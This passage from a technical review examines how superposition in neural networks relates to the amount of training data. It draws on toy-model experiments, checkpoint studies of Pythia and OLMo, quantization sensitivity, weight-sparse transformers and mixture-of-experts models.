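Between the two regimes, the error on new examples rose before it fell, a pattern called double descent. Henighan and colleagues trained on four random datasets at each size and found the peak in the average error. The peak was only about 1.01, compared with 1 for a network that always outputs zeros, since every example has length 1. Wider networks showed the same pattern. In networks with four dimensions, more passes through the data made the peak larger, and strong weight decay, which shrinks the weights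 a little at every training step, removed it.

### When networks switch to general features

Adam Jermyn, then an independent researcher, repeated the experiment for a comment published with the paper. He found the same regimes, but general features emerged at 20,000 examples instead of 5,000, and the peak error reached 5,000 instead of 1.01. Neither he nor the original team found the reason. Marius Hobbhahn, then a doctoral student, used 1,000 features, each active on 1% of inputs, and saw similar arrangements and the same double descent, with datasets about ten times smaller.

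Hobbhahn's result fits an explanation that Jermyn tested. Changing the frequency of the features moved the point at which general features appeared, but changing the weight decay did not. General features appeared when the dataset contained each feature about ten times. This resembles the threshold r in the earlier estimate of how many features a body of text offers, although here the network was trained on each of those ten examples 50,000 times.

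The rule worked less well for wider networks. Jermyn also noticed that the largest feature dimensionalities kept falling as the dataset grew beyond the switch, but called this puzzling and did not establish a cause. Falling dimensionality could mean that features were sharing space more tightly, so this gives the claim a little support.

In the original experiments, networks stored individual examples when trained on up to about 1,000 samples and general features when trained on more than about 10,000, but what they did in between was unclear. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2023), Jermyn, Chris Olah and Tom Henighan reported that much of the confusion came from poor optimization, because optimizing in two dimensions is hard. They trained networks at several learning rates and compared the best results. With better optimization, memorizing gave the lowest training error up to about 500,000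 samples. Over that range, the networks gradually shifted from storing single examples to storing clusters of examples with features in common.

The dataset size at which general features take over therefore depends on how well training works as well as on the data. The network has 30,000 parameters, so 10,000 examples is a third of an example per parameter and 500,000 is about 17. These ratios are not equivalent to tokens per parameter, because each example has ten active features and the network trained on each example tens of thousands of times, whereas a language model trains on most of its text only once or a few times.

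The theoretical study *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023) examined six features in two dimensions. It gives evidence that the statistically preferred solution switches between variants of a four-feature arrangement as the sample size changes. Here too, more data can reorganize a network without adding features.

These measures are harder to apply to networks whose features nobody designed. Olah tried a version of the example measure on a network with 512 hidden units that recognizes handwritten digits. Most training images had similar values, but a few odd-looking ones had values almost 100 times higher, perhaps because the network had memorized them.

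In *Disentangling Feature Learning from Generalization in Neural Networks*, Göring, London and colleagues (2025) trained larger networks on 100 or 20,000 examples of an artificial function, with either correct or shuffled labels. With 100 examples, feature dimensionality looked similar for both kinds of label. With 20,000, it differed, but the paper's text and figure caption contradict each other about which labels gave the sparser pattern. Rescaling the network's output also changed feature dimensionality considerably, so it is hard to attribute a change in it to data unless the other training settings stay the same.

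### Repeated data

Some passages recur many times in the training text of language models. Jermyn imitated this by copying one example several times within a large dataset. In a set of 30,000 examples, an example that appeared five times replaced one of the five general features in the pentagon. When more than five different examples were repeated, the network stored five of them and no general features. The two dimensions held five items in every case, so repetition did not make the packing denser.

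A rough calculation gives the number of copies needed. A feature of frequency p occurs in Tp examples, so learning it reduces the total error by an amount proportional to Tp. One example contains about dp active features, so memorizing an example with R copies reduces the error by an amount proportional to Rdp. Memorizing therefore reduces the error more when R is larger than about T/d, which means a passage has to recur more often to displace a feature when there is more varied data. In Jermyn's experiments, the threshold was near 0.4T/d for large datasets and higher for small ones.

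Hernandez, Brown and colleagues studied repetition in actual language models in *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data* (2022). They trained every model on 100 billion tokens. Typically, 90% of the tokens were unique and the other 10% came from a small subset that they repeated. They varied the size of this subset, the share of repeated tokens and the size of the model.

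Repeating data a few times or a very large number of times did little harm. A model with 800 million parameters did worst when 0.1% of its data was repeated about 100 times, performing nearly as badly as a model with 340 million. The damage peaked at about the point where the model had memorized the repeated text. All versions of the 800-million-parameter model were trained on 125 tokens per parameter, so that ratio can't explain the differences in performance.

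Repeated data harmed some abilities more than others. When 3% of the tokens were repeats, the model's overall error rose no more than if it had lost 15% of its parameters, but its ability to continue a paragraph copied several times fell, in the worst case, as if it had shrunk to a third of its size. Induction heads, the parts of a model that continue a pattern by finding an earlier occurrence of it, also deteriorated disproportionately.

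Hernandez and colleagues suspected that memorizing the repeated text uses up a large share of the model's capacity. The storage figures from the previous section make this plausible. The repeated subset contained 100 million tokens, and if each takes about 4 bits to memorize, that is 0.4 billion bits. Allen-Zhu and Li measured a capacity of 1 bit per parameter for facts seen 100 times, which would let the model store about 0.8 billion bits. Morris and colleagues measured 3.6 bits per parameter, which would raise the total to about 2.9 billion. The repeated text would then occupy between a seventh and a half of the model's capacity.

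The study did not measure superposition, so it doesn't show whether memorized passages replaced general features, as they did in Jermyn's networks. The harm to copying is consistent with that.

### Changing the density with weight decay

In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) changed the density of superposition without changing the data. Their network was almost the same as that of Elhage and colleagues. It had 1,000 features, whose frequencies followed a power law, and it received fresh inputs at every step. They varied the weight decay and the width.

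With strong weight decay, the network represented about as many features as it had dimensions. Liu and colleagues also used negative weight decay, which pushes every feature vector towards length 1, and the network then represented nearly all the features. At a width of 100, changing this one training setting therefore raised the density from about 1 feature per dimension to about 10. This also makes it hard to attribute differences between language models to the amount of text they were trained on, since their developers may have used different training settings too.

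The experiment was mainly meant to explain why larger models make fewer errors. When superposition is weak, most of the error comes from features the network drops. If the network keeps the m most frequent features, this error falls as m^(−(a−1)), as in the quantization model, so the benefit of extra width depends on the frequency exponent a.

When superposition is strong, the error comes from interference:

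1. Suppose that only feature j is active. The readout of feature i picks up the overlap wᵢ·wⱼ, which contributes (wᵢ·wⱼ)² to the squared error.
2. A direction of length 1 has m squared coordinates that add up to 1, so they average 1/m.
3. If the directions point evenly in all directions, the squared overlap between two of them is therefore also 1/m on average.
4. The error falls as 1/m, almost regardless of how frequent the different features are.

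In the experiments, the error fell roughly as 1/m when feature frequencies were not too uneven. For steep power laws it fell faster, with an exponent close to 2(a − 1), because frequent features had much smaller overlaps than rare ones. Guo and colleagues later found that the 1/m law also requires a network above the critical width. In narrower networks, the dropped features dominate the error, and adding width reduces it only slowly.

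The same geometry shows that once there are many more features than dimensions, the average overlap depends little on the number of features per dimension. For d directions of equal length in m dimensions, the smallest possible average squared overlap between pairs is (d − m)/(m(d − 1)). This is about 0.9/m at 10 features per dimension and 0.99/m at 100, so ten times as many features raise the minimum by only about 10%. The interference on one readout also depends on how many features are active at once, and adding rare features hardly changes that number.

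Liu and colleagues then tested the 1/m law on four families of open language models, OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia, with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each token in the vocabulary as a feature and took its direction from the corresponding row of the language-model head, the matrix that turns the final activation into a score for every possible next token. The average squared overlap between these rows was roughly 1/m. The part of the prediction error that depends on model size fell as m to the power −0.91 ± 0.04, and a separate estimate from the Chinchilla models gave an exponent of −0.88 ± 0.06.

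Both exponents are close to the predicted −1, but they are only indirect evidence about superposition. Randomly chosen directions would also have an average squared overlap of 1/m. Wider models usually have more layers too, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that errors in processing across layers may shrink at a similar rate. Shi and colleagues conclude that the measurements support a particular interpretation of the language-model head but do not identify what causes the error to fall throughout the network.

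Treating tokens as features is an even larger limitation when studying the effect of data. The developer fixes the vocabulary before training, so more training text can't add to it. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and 4,000 dimensions, the head has 12.5 of these features per dimension whether the model trains on a billion tokens or a trillion. The number of features more abstract than tokens could grow with the training data without changing this ratio. Liu and colleagues did not study how the error changes with dataset size. They expected this to be harder to explain under strong superposition, because it depends on how the angles between directions develop during training.

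### Training for longer

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied training time in *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics*. They generated new data at every step, so longer runs also used more data. Each input drew on 1,024 possible features, whose frequencies followed a power law. The network had to reproduce these features, in some runs with less weight on the rarer ones. To create superposition, they compressed the features into 32 to 512 numbers using fixed random directions. Training could change only the constants the network added at the end and how it processed these numbers. For comparison, they trained a network with 1,024 dimensions and no superposition.

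The network without superposition learned features in order of frequency, and the number learned grew with training time t as t^(1/a), the growth law from the previous section. When all features carry equal weight, the remaining error falls as t^(−(a−1)/a). For a = 1.1, this is about t^(−0.09), so ten times as much training removes only 19% of the error.

With superposition, the exponent was close to 1 for every frequency law Chen and colleagues tried. At that rate, ten times as much training removes 90% of the error. The reported speed-up of up to tenfold refers to this difference in exponents. It applies only to the middle of training, because the compressed network eventually reaches an error it can't reduce further, while the wide network's error can keep falling towards zero.

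Chen and colleagues attribute the faster learning to the mixing of frequent and rare features in every compressed number. A change that improves the frequent features therefore tends to affect the rare ones too. At one point in training, the wide network had learned roughly 400 features and hardly started on the others, while the compressed network was learning all 1,024 at similar rates. Why the exponent is close to 1 remains unexplained. The comparison also isn't perfectly controlled, because the wide network lacked the final ReLU and the added constants.

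Chen and colleagues fixed the number of features and dimensions in advance, so their experiment cannot show whether more data makes superposition denser. It does raise a doubt about the quantization model's assumption that a network learns one thing after another. In the compressed networks, rare features were present from the start, and further training made all features more accurate. If language models learn similarly, some of the extra text would improve features they already represent instead of adding new ones.

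## Language models measured as their training data grow

Developers who save a language model at intervals during pretraining get a series of checkpoints, each with the same number of parameters as the last but more training tokens. This is the nearest available thing to an experiment on the amount of data. Researchers mostly use Pythia, because its developer, EleutherAI, released 154 checkpoints of each model and trained every size on the same 300 billion tokens in the same order. One training step covers about 2.1 million tokens, which gives these ratios:

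| Model | Tokens per parameter at step 1,000 | Tokens per parameter at the final step, 143,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 30 | 4,300 |
| Pythia-160M | 13 | 1,900 |
| Pythia-410M | 5 | 730 |
| Pythia-1B | 2 | 300 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.3 | 43 |
| Pythia-12B | 0.2 | 25 |

The other common choice is OLMo 2. Its models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters each trained on about 4 trillion tokens, so they ended at roughly 4,000 and 570 tokens per parameter.

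### How many dimensions the activations use

Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, measured effective rank, an estimate of how many dimensions a model's activations really use. The calculation takes the activations for many texts and finds their principal axes, the perpendicular directions along which they vary most. If axis i accounts for a share pᵢ of the variance, the effective rank is

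exp(−Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ).

Four axes with equal shares of the variance give an effective rank of 4. If one axis has 70% of the variance and the other three have 10% each, the effective rank is 2.6.

At each checkpoint, they took the last layer's activation on the final token of 15,000 web texts. Effective rank went through three phases in both families. It collapsed while the learning rate rose to its peak (1,430 steps, or about 3 billion tokens, in Pythia), expanded two- to threefold, then fell again as the variance concentrated in fewer directions. They define the change from expansion to compression by the shape of the curve, not by a token count, and OLMo 2 7B seems to go through further rounds of both late in its run.

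The phases coincide with changes in what the models can do. Li and colleagues compared Pythia's predictions with those of a program that looks up the longest matching phrase, usually about four tokens, in the training text. Agreement peaked late in the expansion phase. Accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, rose mostly during the compression phase.

Effective rank can't show whether a model adds features during expansion or squeezes them together during compression, because it can never exceed the layer's width m. If all features are equally common and their directions are spread evenly, the effective rank is m whether there are 10 features per dimension or 100. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) ran into the same limit with a related approach in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*.

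Effective rank can fall while a network is learning to distinguish more things. Li and colleagues reproduced the three phases in a small linear network that sorts inputs into classes and has fewer dimensions than classes. The network separated the common classes first, and effective rank grew as the network became more confident about them. It then began to separate the rare classes, but it had no spare dimensions for them, so it reused directions already used for other classes, and effective rank fell. The compression phase disappeared when the classes were equally common or the network had enough dimensions. This is close to the mechanism behind the claim, in which rare items must share space already taken, but nobody has shown that it explains the compression phase in language models.

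Directions with little variance can still be important. When Li and colleagues kept only the ten axes with the most variance, Pythia-1B's accuracy on four-way science questions fell from 84% to 23%, about what guessing would give. When they removed those ten axes and kept all the others, accuracy was 85%.

Effective rank also changes with the kind of data and the training method. Cheng, Aletras and Valentino (2026), in *Logic Before Language*, trained models with 254 million parameters on about 109 billion tokens of educational web text, and gave some of them 2.5 billion tokens of symbolic data first. Effective rank rose and then fell in these models too, but after the same amount of ordinary text it was lower in models that had started with formal logic than in the others. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, Li and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning raised effective rank and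 reinforcement learning lowered it.

### Following features from one checkpoint to the next

Dictionaries fitted to separate checkpoints are hard to compare because the latents in each are numbered arbitrarily. Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, used a crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder fitted to several checkpoints at once. On a given token, each latent has one value for all checkpoints but a separate direction in each. If the model lacks the feature at a checkpoint, the sparsity penalty shrinks that checkpoint's direction towards zero, so its length indicates how strongly the feature is present.

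Researchers fitted crosscoders to the middle layers of Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B at 32 checkpoints. Some features were present in the random starting weights and gradually faded. Most of the others began to form around step 1,000, at about the time feature directions turned almost at right angles to their earlier directions. After that, they rotated slowly. Features that respond to the previous token appeared between steps 1,000 and 5,000, while those that help continue a repeated pattern mostly appeared between steps 10,000 and 100,000.

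Most of the features that emerged during training lasted for more than 60% of the 32 checkpoints, or about 19. That is close to the maximum for a feature that appears at step 1,000, which can be present in at most 21 because 11 checkpoints come earlier. If features rarely disappear and new ones keep forming, the number present at once must grow. This is the best direct evidence from language models for the first step of the claim.

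It provides little evidence about the effect of tokens per parameter, though. The main wave of features starts at step 1,000 in both models, even though that step corresponds to 13 tokens per parameter in the smaller model and 0.3 in the larger. The timing seems to depend on the training step, or on something tied to it such as the learning rate, which is still rising at that point.

A crosscoder also cannot show how many features a model has, because the researchers choose the dictionary size. Ge and colleagues used 98,304 latents for the smaller model (128 per dimension) and 32,768 for the larger one (8 per dimension). Features too rare to be assigned a latent are missing from the results at every checkpoint, and extra data should mostly add rare features.

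It is also unclear when a changing feature should count as a new one. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) describes crosscoders fitted to two or three checkpoints at a time, including Pythia after 1 billion, 4 billion and 286 billion tokens. Early features tended to respond to particular word fragments, such as "-ans", while later ones responded to whole classes of words, such as nouns formed from verbs. This shift continued after the model's accuracy had levelled off. Someone counting features could treat it as growth, replacement or merging. When the checkpoints were further apart, more latents were never active, and replacing the activations with the crosscoder's reconstruction raised the prediction error by about 0.35, compared with mostly less than 0.2 otherwise.

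*The Birth of Knowledge* (Sawmya, Adler and Shavit, 2025) reports much larger growth. They fitted a sparse autoencoder to the last checkpoint of Pythia-12B, using about 26,000 exam questions, and tested how many of its labelled concepts were active at 24 earlier checkpoints. The share of concepts that were active was below 3% for the first 1,000 steps and above 99% at the end. But an autoencoder fitted to the last checkpoint is biased towards late features. It would miss an early feature that later disappeared, and a feature whose direction later rotated could look absent at earlier checkpoints. The share also fell by 32 percentage points between steps 20,000 and 30,000 and then rose by 56 by step 40,000, which looks more like rotation than like the model losing and relearning a third of the concepts. The autoencoder had 512 latents for 5,120 dimensions, and only one was active per question,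 so it could describe broad subjects but not features in superposition.

*Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) applied the crosscoder idea to weights instead of activations. Its dictionary covers the rows of the language-model head, one for each token in the vocabulary, at 32 checkpoints of three Pythia models and OLMo 2 7B. The dictionary explained 81% to 92% of the variance, and each row used about 1% to 2% of the latents. In Pythia, the rows reorganized between steps 512 and 1,600, which is 0.4% to 1.1% of the way through training, and word categories such as animals became recognizable from the rows alone.

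In some cases, a model's activations contained information before its output head could use it. Given "The keys to the cabinet", an early checkpoint of Pythia-1B assigned a higher probability to "is" than to "are". When He and colleagues passed the same activation through the final checkpoint's output head, "are" had the higher probability. A test based on the model's answers would therefore date its learning of subject-verb agreement too late.

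They also trained models with 31 million parameters on the same 10 billion tokens, in the same order and from the same starting weights, changing only the learning rate of the head. A higher rate made the head develop earlier but had little effect on the final prediction error. Since the data and parameter count were identical, a difference in when features appear need not come from either, which matters for every result in this section. However, as with Liu, Liu and Gore's overlaps between token directions, more data can't add rows to the head.

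### Training as lossy compression

Lossy compression saves space by discarding information that matters little for some purpose, as a JPEG file does with subtle variations in colour. In *Learning is Forgetting*, Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026) argue that pretraining compresses text in this way, keeping what helps to predict the next tokens. They estimate complexity, which is how much information the activations contain about the input tokens, and expressivity, which is how much they contain about the tokens that follow. A model is optimally compressed when the two are equal, meaning that it keeps only the information about the input that helps with the prediction.

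To estimate these quantities, they rescaled every activation to length 1 and compared it with a fixed set of random directions. This shows how widely the activations are spread and how much the spread narrows once the current token is known. They used 10,000 web texts and looked at sequences of no more than four tokens, because longer contexts rarely repeat.

In OLMo 2 7B, expressivity rose first. Complexity began to fall slowly at about the point where the prediction error started to level off, and it kept falling for most of training. The 32-billion-parameter model did the same. The 1-billion-parameter model completed the first phase but then oscillated and drifted slowly away from the optimum. Conklin and colleagues suggest that a model needs a minimum number of parameters to compress data of a given complexity.

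The smallest model also had the most tokens per parameter, so this result could support the claim. It could equally be an effect of size, since nobody trained the 7-billion-parameter model at the same ratio. The result also does not fit well with the work on effective rank, in which Li and colleagues found a compression phase in Pythia models as small as 160 million parameters.

Compression in this sense differs from superposition. Complexity falls when activations depend less on which token the model has just read. This can happen when features of the wider context take up a larger share of the activation, so complexity could fall while the number of features rises. Across 47 open models, those that scored better on benchmarks devoted proportionally less of their information to single tokens and more to short sequences. In *I am, myself, a lossy compression*, an essay accompanying the paper,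 Conklin says that a model "has to forget", which is the alternative to denser packing described earlier.

### Effective features per dimension

Bereska and colleagues came closest to measuring the density of superposition itself. Their method starts from a sparse autoencoder and adds up each latent's activity over many inputs. If latent i accounts for a share pᵢ of the total activity, the number of effective features is

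F = exp(−Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ),

and F/m is the estimated number of features per dimension. The formula is the one for effective rank, but it applies to latents instead of principal axes, so F can be larger than m.

They tested it on 100 toy networks that each represent 20 features with 5 neurons. Estimates from sparse autoencoders correlated at 0.94 with values calculated directly from the networks' weights. In another test, F stopped rising as the dictionary grew if the sparsity penalty was strong enough. With a weak penalty, F kept rising because the autoencoder kept splitting features into smaller pieces.

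Their only result for language models is a comparison of the layers of the finished Pythia-70M. The number of effective features was highest in an early MLP layer, where about 21,000 latents were active. The paper's text puts that number at 5,600, but a figure caption puts it at 10,000, so the density is either about 11 or about 20 features per dimension. Pythia-70M had been trained on 4,300 tokens per parameter, but without the same measurement at earlier checkpoints, it is unclear whether the extra text contributed to that density.

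Their only experiment that tracked F over time used a small network learning arithmetic from a fixed set of examples. F dropped sharply when the network stopped memorizing answers and learned the general rule. In this case, longer training on the same data reduced the number of effective features.

Even a series of measurements over pretraining might miss the growth the claim predicts, because F gives little weight to rare features. If one latent accounts for half of the activity and 999 others share the rest equally, F is only 63. In the earlier example with a = 1.2, the number of learnable features grew 46-fold between 20 and 2,000 tokens per parameter, but F would rise only from about 320 to about 560 if every feature were equally strong when active and the autoencoder found them all. Bereska and colleagues recommend using F for comparisons, not as a literal count.

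### Do the weights have less room to spare?

If a model stores more as training continues, its weights should have less spare capacity, so small changes to them should do more damage. Kumar and colleagues reported such an effect in *Scaling Laws for Precision* (2024), based on more than 465 training runs. They studied quantization, which rounds a model's weights to fewer bits so that it needs fewer computing resources to run. Rounding hurt models more when they had trained on more data, and past some point, additional data would make the rounded model worse.

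Another explanation is the learning rate, which developers usually lower towards the end of training. *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness* (2025) describes an experiment that separates its effect from that of the amount of data. The researchers trained models at a constant learning rate, then lowered it at different points, producing finished models trained on between 10 billion and 100 billion tokens. The damage from rounding rose only slightly while the learning rate was constant, then jumped as the rate fell, reaching a similar level in all the finished models. With a more conventional schedule, the damage did vary with the length of training, but the peak learning rate mattered more. These results are strong evidence against using quantization damage to measure how full the weights are.

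Model size is a further complication. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) disabled some of the attention heads that Pythia models use to retrieve a name from earlier in a sentence. They compared models at the same amount of direct damage, a drop of 0.5 in the margin by which the right name outscores the wrong one. The rest of the network made up for the whole drop in Pythia-410M, but in Pythia-12B a drop of 0.38 remained. Rounding or removing heads gave a similar pattern.

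Pythia-410M has 730 tokens per parameter and Pythia-12B only 25, so the model with the higher ratio coped better. This is the opposite of what we would expect if its weights were fuller. But size and ratio change together, and the result concerns one narrow task. Gupta and colleagues trace part of the difference to heads in small models that suppress the right name, but suppress it less when the retrieval heads fail. This mechanism has no obvious connection with storage.

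Rounding can also alter features without much effect on a model's predictions. In *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization*, Duan (2026) kept a sparse autoencoder fixed and compared its latents before and after rounding the model's weights. Duan counted a latent as surviving if the correlation between its activity before and after rounding was above 0.9.

| Bits per weight | Latents surviving in Pythia-70M | Latents surviving in Gemma 2 2B |
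|---|---|---|
| 8 | 98% | 99% |
| 7 | 86% | 81% |
| 6 | 62% | 51% |
| 5 | 38% | 28% |
| 4 | 15% | 12% |

At 7 bits, Gemma predicted text slightly better than before quantization, although 19% of its latents had degraded. Most studies of quantization track only prediction error, so they can miss changes to the features. Duan did not vary the length of training, and left out latents active on fewer than one token in a thousand. That cut-off would exclude most of the features that extra text adds.

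In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025), Springer and colleagues compared two versions of a 1-billion-parameter OLMo model, one pretrained on 2.3 trillion tokens and the other on 3 trillion. After the same instruction tuning, the version with more pretraining did over 2% worse on several benchmarks. They attribute this to the weights becoming more sensitive to any change as pretraining continues.

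Li and colleagues ran a related test by fine-tuning checkpoints of OLMo 2 1B on a set of human–assistant conversations. Later checkpoints fitted that set better, but their error on a different set of conversations levelled off or rose slightly. A language model also judged their answers against those of the same checkpoints tuned on the second set. The win rate of the versions tuned on the first set fell from 14% to 9% as pretraining went on, so the choice of tuning data affected later checkpoints more.

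Crowded weights would explain this sensitivity. So would training that ends in a narrower solution, where a small change to the weights raises the error steeply regardless of how many features the model has. None of these fine-tuning experiments measured features, so they can't distinguish between the two explanations.

### What a direct test would need

No published study seems to have trained one architecture at several ratios of tokens to parameters and compared how well its features can be recovered. Ge and colleagues came close when they fitted a separate sparse autoencoder, with identical settings, to each of their Pythia checkpoints. They did this to check that the crosscoder performed as well as ordinary autoencoders. They compared variance explained and the number of active latents, which measure how well a dictionary reproduces activations but not whether its latents match the model's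 features.

Checkpoints from a single run are also a poor substitute for separately trained models, because they share one learning-rate schedule. Halfway through a run of 300 billion tokens, the learning rate is still high, whereas a model planned for 150 billion tokens would have finished with a low one. Both the learning rate and its decay affect the measurements in this section, so a difference between an early and a late checkpoint can't safely be attributed to the amount of data. Comparing the finished models of one family avoids this but brings back the problem that the smallest model always has the highest data-to-parameter ratio.

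The quantization experiment suggests a better design. Researchers could train one model at a constant learning rate, branch off copies at different token counts, decay the learning rate in each copy, and fit the same kind of dictionary to all of them. The copies would then differ mainly in the amount of training data. Judging the dictionaries would still be difficult without a list of the model's true features.

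## Networks that give each feature more room

Researchers can also test the claim by changing the network instead of the data. If features share dimensions because a network lacks capacity, a network with more capacity per feature should have less interference and be easier to interpret.

### Splitting neurons

In *Expand Neurons, Not Parameters*, Kong, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) gave networks more neurons without adding nonzero parameters. They trained a small network, then split each neuron into two or four pieces. Each piece kept the original weights for its share of the inputs and had zeros for the rest. They pruned the smallest weights to make up for the extra output connections, then trained the split network and the original for equally long.

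The first experiment used a logic task with known features. Each group of four inputs counted as one feature, and the right answer was "true" if every input in at least one group was on. With eight groups and eight neurons, the original network got 78.7% of test cases right. Splitting every neuron in two raised this to 99.4% when each group's inputs stayed together, and to 88.7% when the split was random.

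Even a random split helps because it removes collisions much faster than it removes useful detectors. Suppose each of a neuron's inputs goes to one of two pieces at random. A group stays intact if its four inputs land in the same piece, which has a probability of 2 × (1/2)⁴ = 1/8. In Kong and colleagues' analysis, two groups collide only if all eight of their inputs land in the same piece, which has a probability of 2 × (1/2)⁸ = 1/128. With enough neurons, each group will probably still be intact in at least one piece.

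Kong and colleagues also found less overlap between the neurons' weights in nearly every setting. Splitting the neurons partly guarantees this, because two pieces of the same neuron have no inputs in common and pieces of different neurons share fewer inputs than the whole neurons did. The gain in accuracy is better evidence, and it was largest in networks with few neurons, where features compete most.

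In image classification, random splits worked about as well as splits based on apparent groups of features. The gains shrank as the networks got wider, but much less when the number of classes grew along with the width. At a fixed width, splitting helped more when there were more classes. This supports the idea that a shortage of neurons causes interference, since adding classes adds features but no neurons. It is also a small-scale version of the claim's third step, although here the variety of the data grew.

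Networks with as many neurons and nonzero weights as the split ones, but with overlapping inputs, generally did worse, so the number of neurons did not by itself explain the split networks' performance. All these networks were small, and none was a transformer, the design behind current language models.

### Transformers with few nonzero weights

Elhage and colleagues theorize that a network in superposition noisily simulates a larger, sparser one. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tried training something like that larger network directly in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. They trained transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. This leaves each neuron with only a few connections, which discourages the model from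 spreading one concept over many neurons.

They tested the models on 20 simple tasks, such as choosing a single or double quotation mark to close a string. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit, or set of connected parts, that could still do the task when every other part was frozen at its average activation. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models with a similar prediction error. Disabling only a task's circuit badly damaged the model's performance on that task.

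The circuit for closing a string has 12 parts and 9 connections. One neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and the second to copy its type.

Another circuit computes how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over the preceding text. The researchers correctly predicted that a long list would dilute this average and make the model close too few brackets. Long lists also caused errors in dense models of similar ability.

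Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of comparable ability, and Gao and colleagues think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the strongest models. Making the weights sparser while keeping the total number of parameters fixed led to smaller circuits but worse predictions. When the researchers made the models wider and kept the number of nonzero weights fixed, the circuits got smaller and the predictions improved. This agrees with Kong and colleagues' result that spreading the same number of connections over more neurons helps.

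The parts of a small circuit may still have other functions. The main bracket-counting circuit uses 6 channels, but those channels have 283 connections to the rest of the network. In circuits for harder tasks, concepts were often still spread over several parts that also did other things. Gao and colleagues suggest that a little superposition may always be worthwhile, or that the models, which are thousands of units wide, would need to be millions wide to avoid it.

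A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), examined single weights instead of circuits. It reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in weight-sparse models can be explained individually, far more than in dense models such as Pythia-70M.

### Mixture-of-experts models

A mixture-of-experts model can add neurons with less extra computation than a dense network. In a dense network, a neuron reserved for a rare feature uses computation on every token, though it is useful on very few. In a mixture-of-experts model, it uses computation only on tokens that the router assigns to its expert. Elhage and colleagues argued in 2022 that if a model uses computation only on active features, the best strategy is to split polysemantic neurons into dedicated ones.

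In *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025) used toy networks like those of Elhage and colleagues to compare a dense network that compressed 100 features into 20 dimensions with networks that divided the 20 dimensions among 4, 10 or 20 experts. The dense network had the most features per dimension, while the networks with experts stayed closer to one feature per dimension.

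However, dividing the dimensions among experts did not increase their total number, so the lower density largely meant that the networks represented fewer features. In a smaller example with 20 features, a dense network with six dimensions represented ten of them, and three experts with two dimensions each represented eight. The dense network had a lower error at every level of sparsity, although the paper's abstract says that mixtures of experts may be more interpretable "without sacrificing performance". The gap in error narrowed as the number of experts grew.

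The trend across 4, 10 and 20 experts is also uncertain, because these networks used 1, 2 and 5 experts per input and the density formula divides by that number. The division is correct if each expert is weighted by how often the router selects it. But the paper also describes the count as an average of router weights that add up to one, and in that case the division alone would make the 20-expert network look five times less dense. The comparison between the dense network and the four-expert network is unaffected, because the latter uses only one expert per input.

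Chaudhari and colleagues also describe a mixture of experts with no superposition and a separate expert for every possible combination of active features. If up to five of 100 features can be active at once, this model needs about 75 million experts.

Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, looked for the predicted difference in 12 language models. They trained simple classifiers to detect 58 concepts, such as parts of speech or types of code, using 1 to 64 neurons. If one neuron is enough, that neuron is close to dedicated to the concept. In experts, classifiers using a single neuron often did nearly as well as those using more, while in dense models they did much worse. The difference was smaller for Mixtral, which uses a quarter of its experts on each token, than for Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses about 6%.

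The comparison gave the experts an advantage, though. Herbst and colleagues tested each expert only on tokens that the router had sent to it, so the router had already done some of the sorting. They then reported the best expert for each concept. They also matched most of the models by active parameters, which gave the mixture-of-experts models more neurons to choose from. In one comparison between models with similar total parameter counts, OLMoE, which has 7 billion parameters and uses 1 billion at a time, still did better than a dense 7-billion-parameter model. But that result is about neurons, so it is weak evidence of how many features share each dimension.

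Unrelated features still share space within each expert. In *RouterInterp*, Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) fitted sparse autoencoders to OLMoE and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. For each expert, they took the 20 latents that best predicted when the router would select it and grouped them by meaning. If an expert specialized in one subject, all 20 would fall into one group, while 20 random latents would fall into about 17 groups. The average was 10.8 groups for OLMoE and 11.3 for gpt-oss-20b.

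This could be superposition on a larger scale, since unrelated features rarely occur together and so interfere little when they share an expert. Lasy and colleagues also give a more mundane explanation. Developers usually train the router to use all experts about equally, so if a batch of text covers only a few subjects, the router has to spread each one over many experts.

*SAE Interprets MoE* (2026) reports that, in three layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B, one or two experts accounted for most of the signal behind most latents, and different experts dominated largely different sets of latents. This is compatible with the result of Lasy and colleagues, because a feature can depend on very few experts even though each expert contributes to many unrelated features. Routing limits which features can interfere with one another, but the features within an expert may still be in superposition.

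OLMoE also shows that a high data-to-parameter ratio doesn't rule out relatively clean neurons. Lasy and colleagues quote a batch size for OLMoE that implies about 5 trillion training tokens, or roughly 700 per parameter.

### Sharing neurons by accident

Neurons can become polysemantic when a network has too few of them for its features. When Elhage and colleagues gave a network five neurons for ten features, every neuron became polysemantic once the features were rare enough. But Lecomte and colleagues show in *What Causes Polysemanticity?* that this can also happen when there are enough neurons for every feature to have its own.

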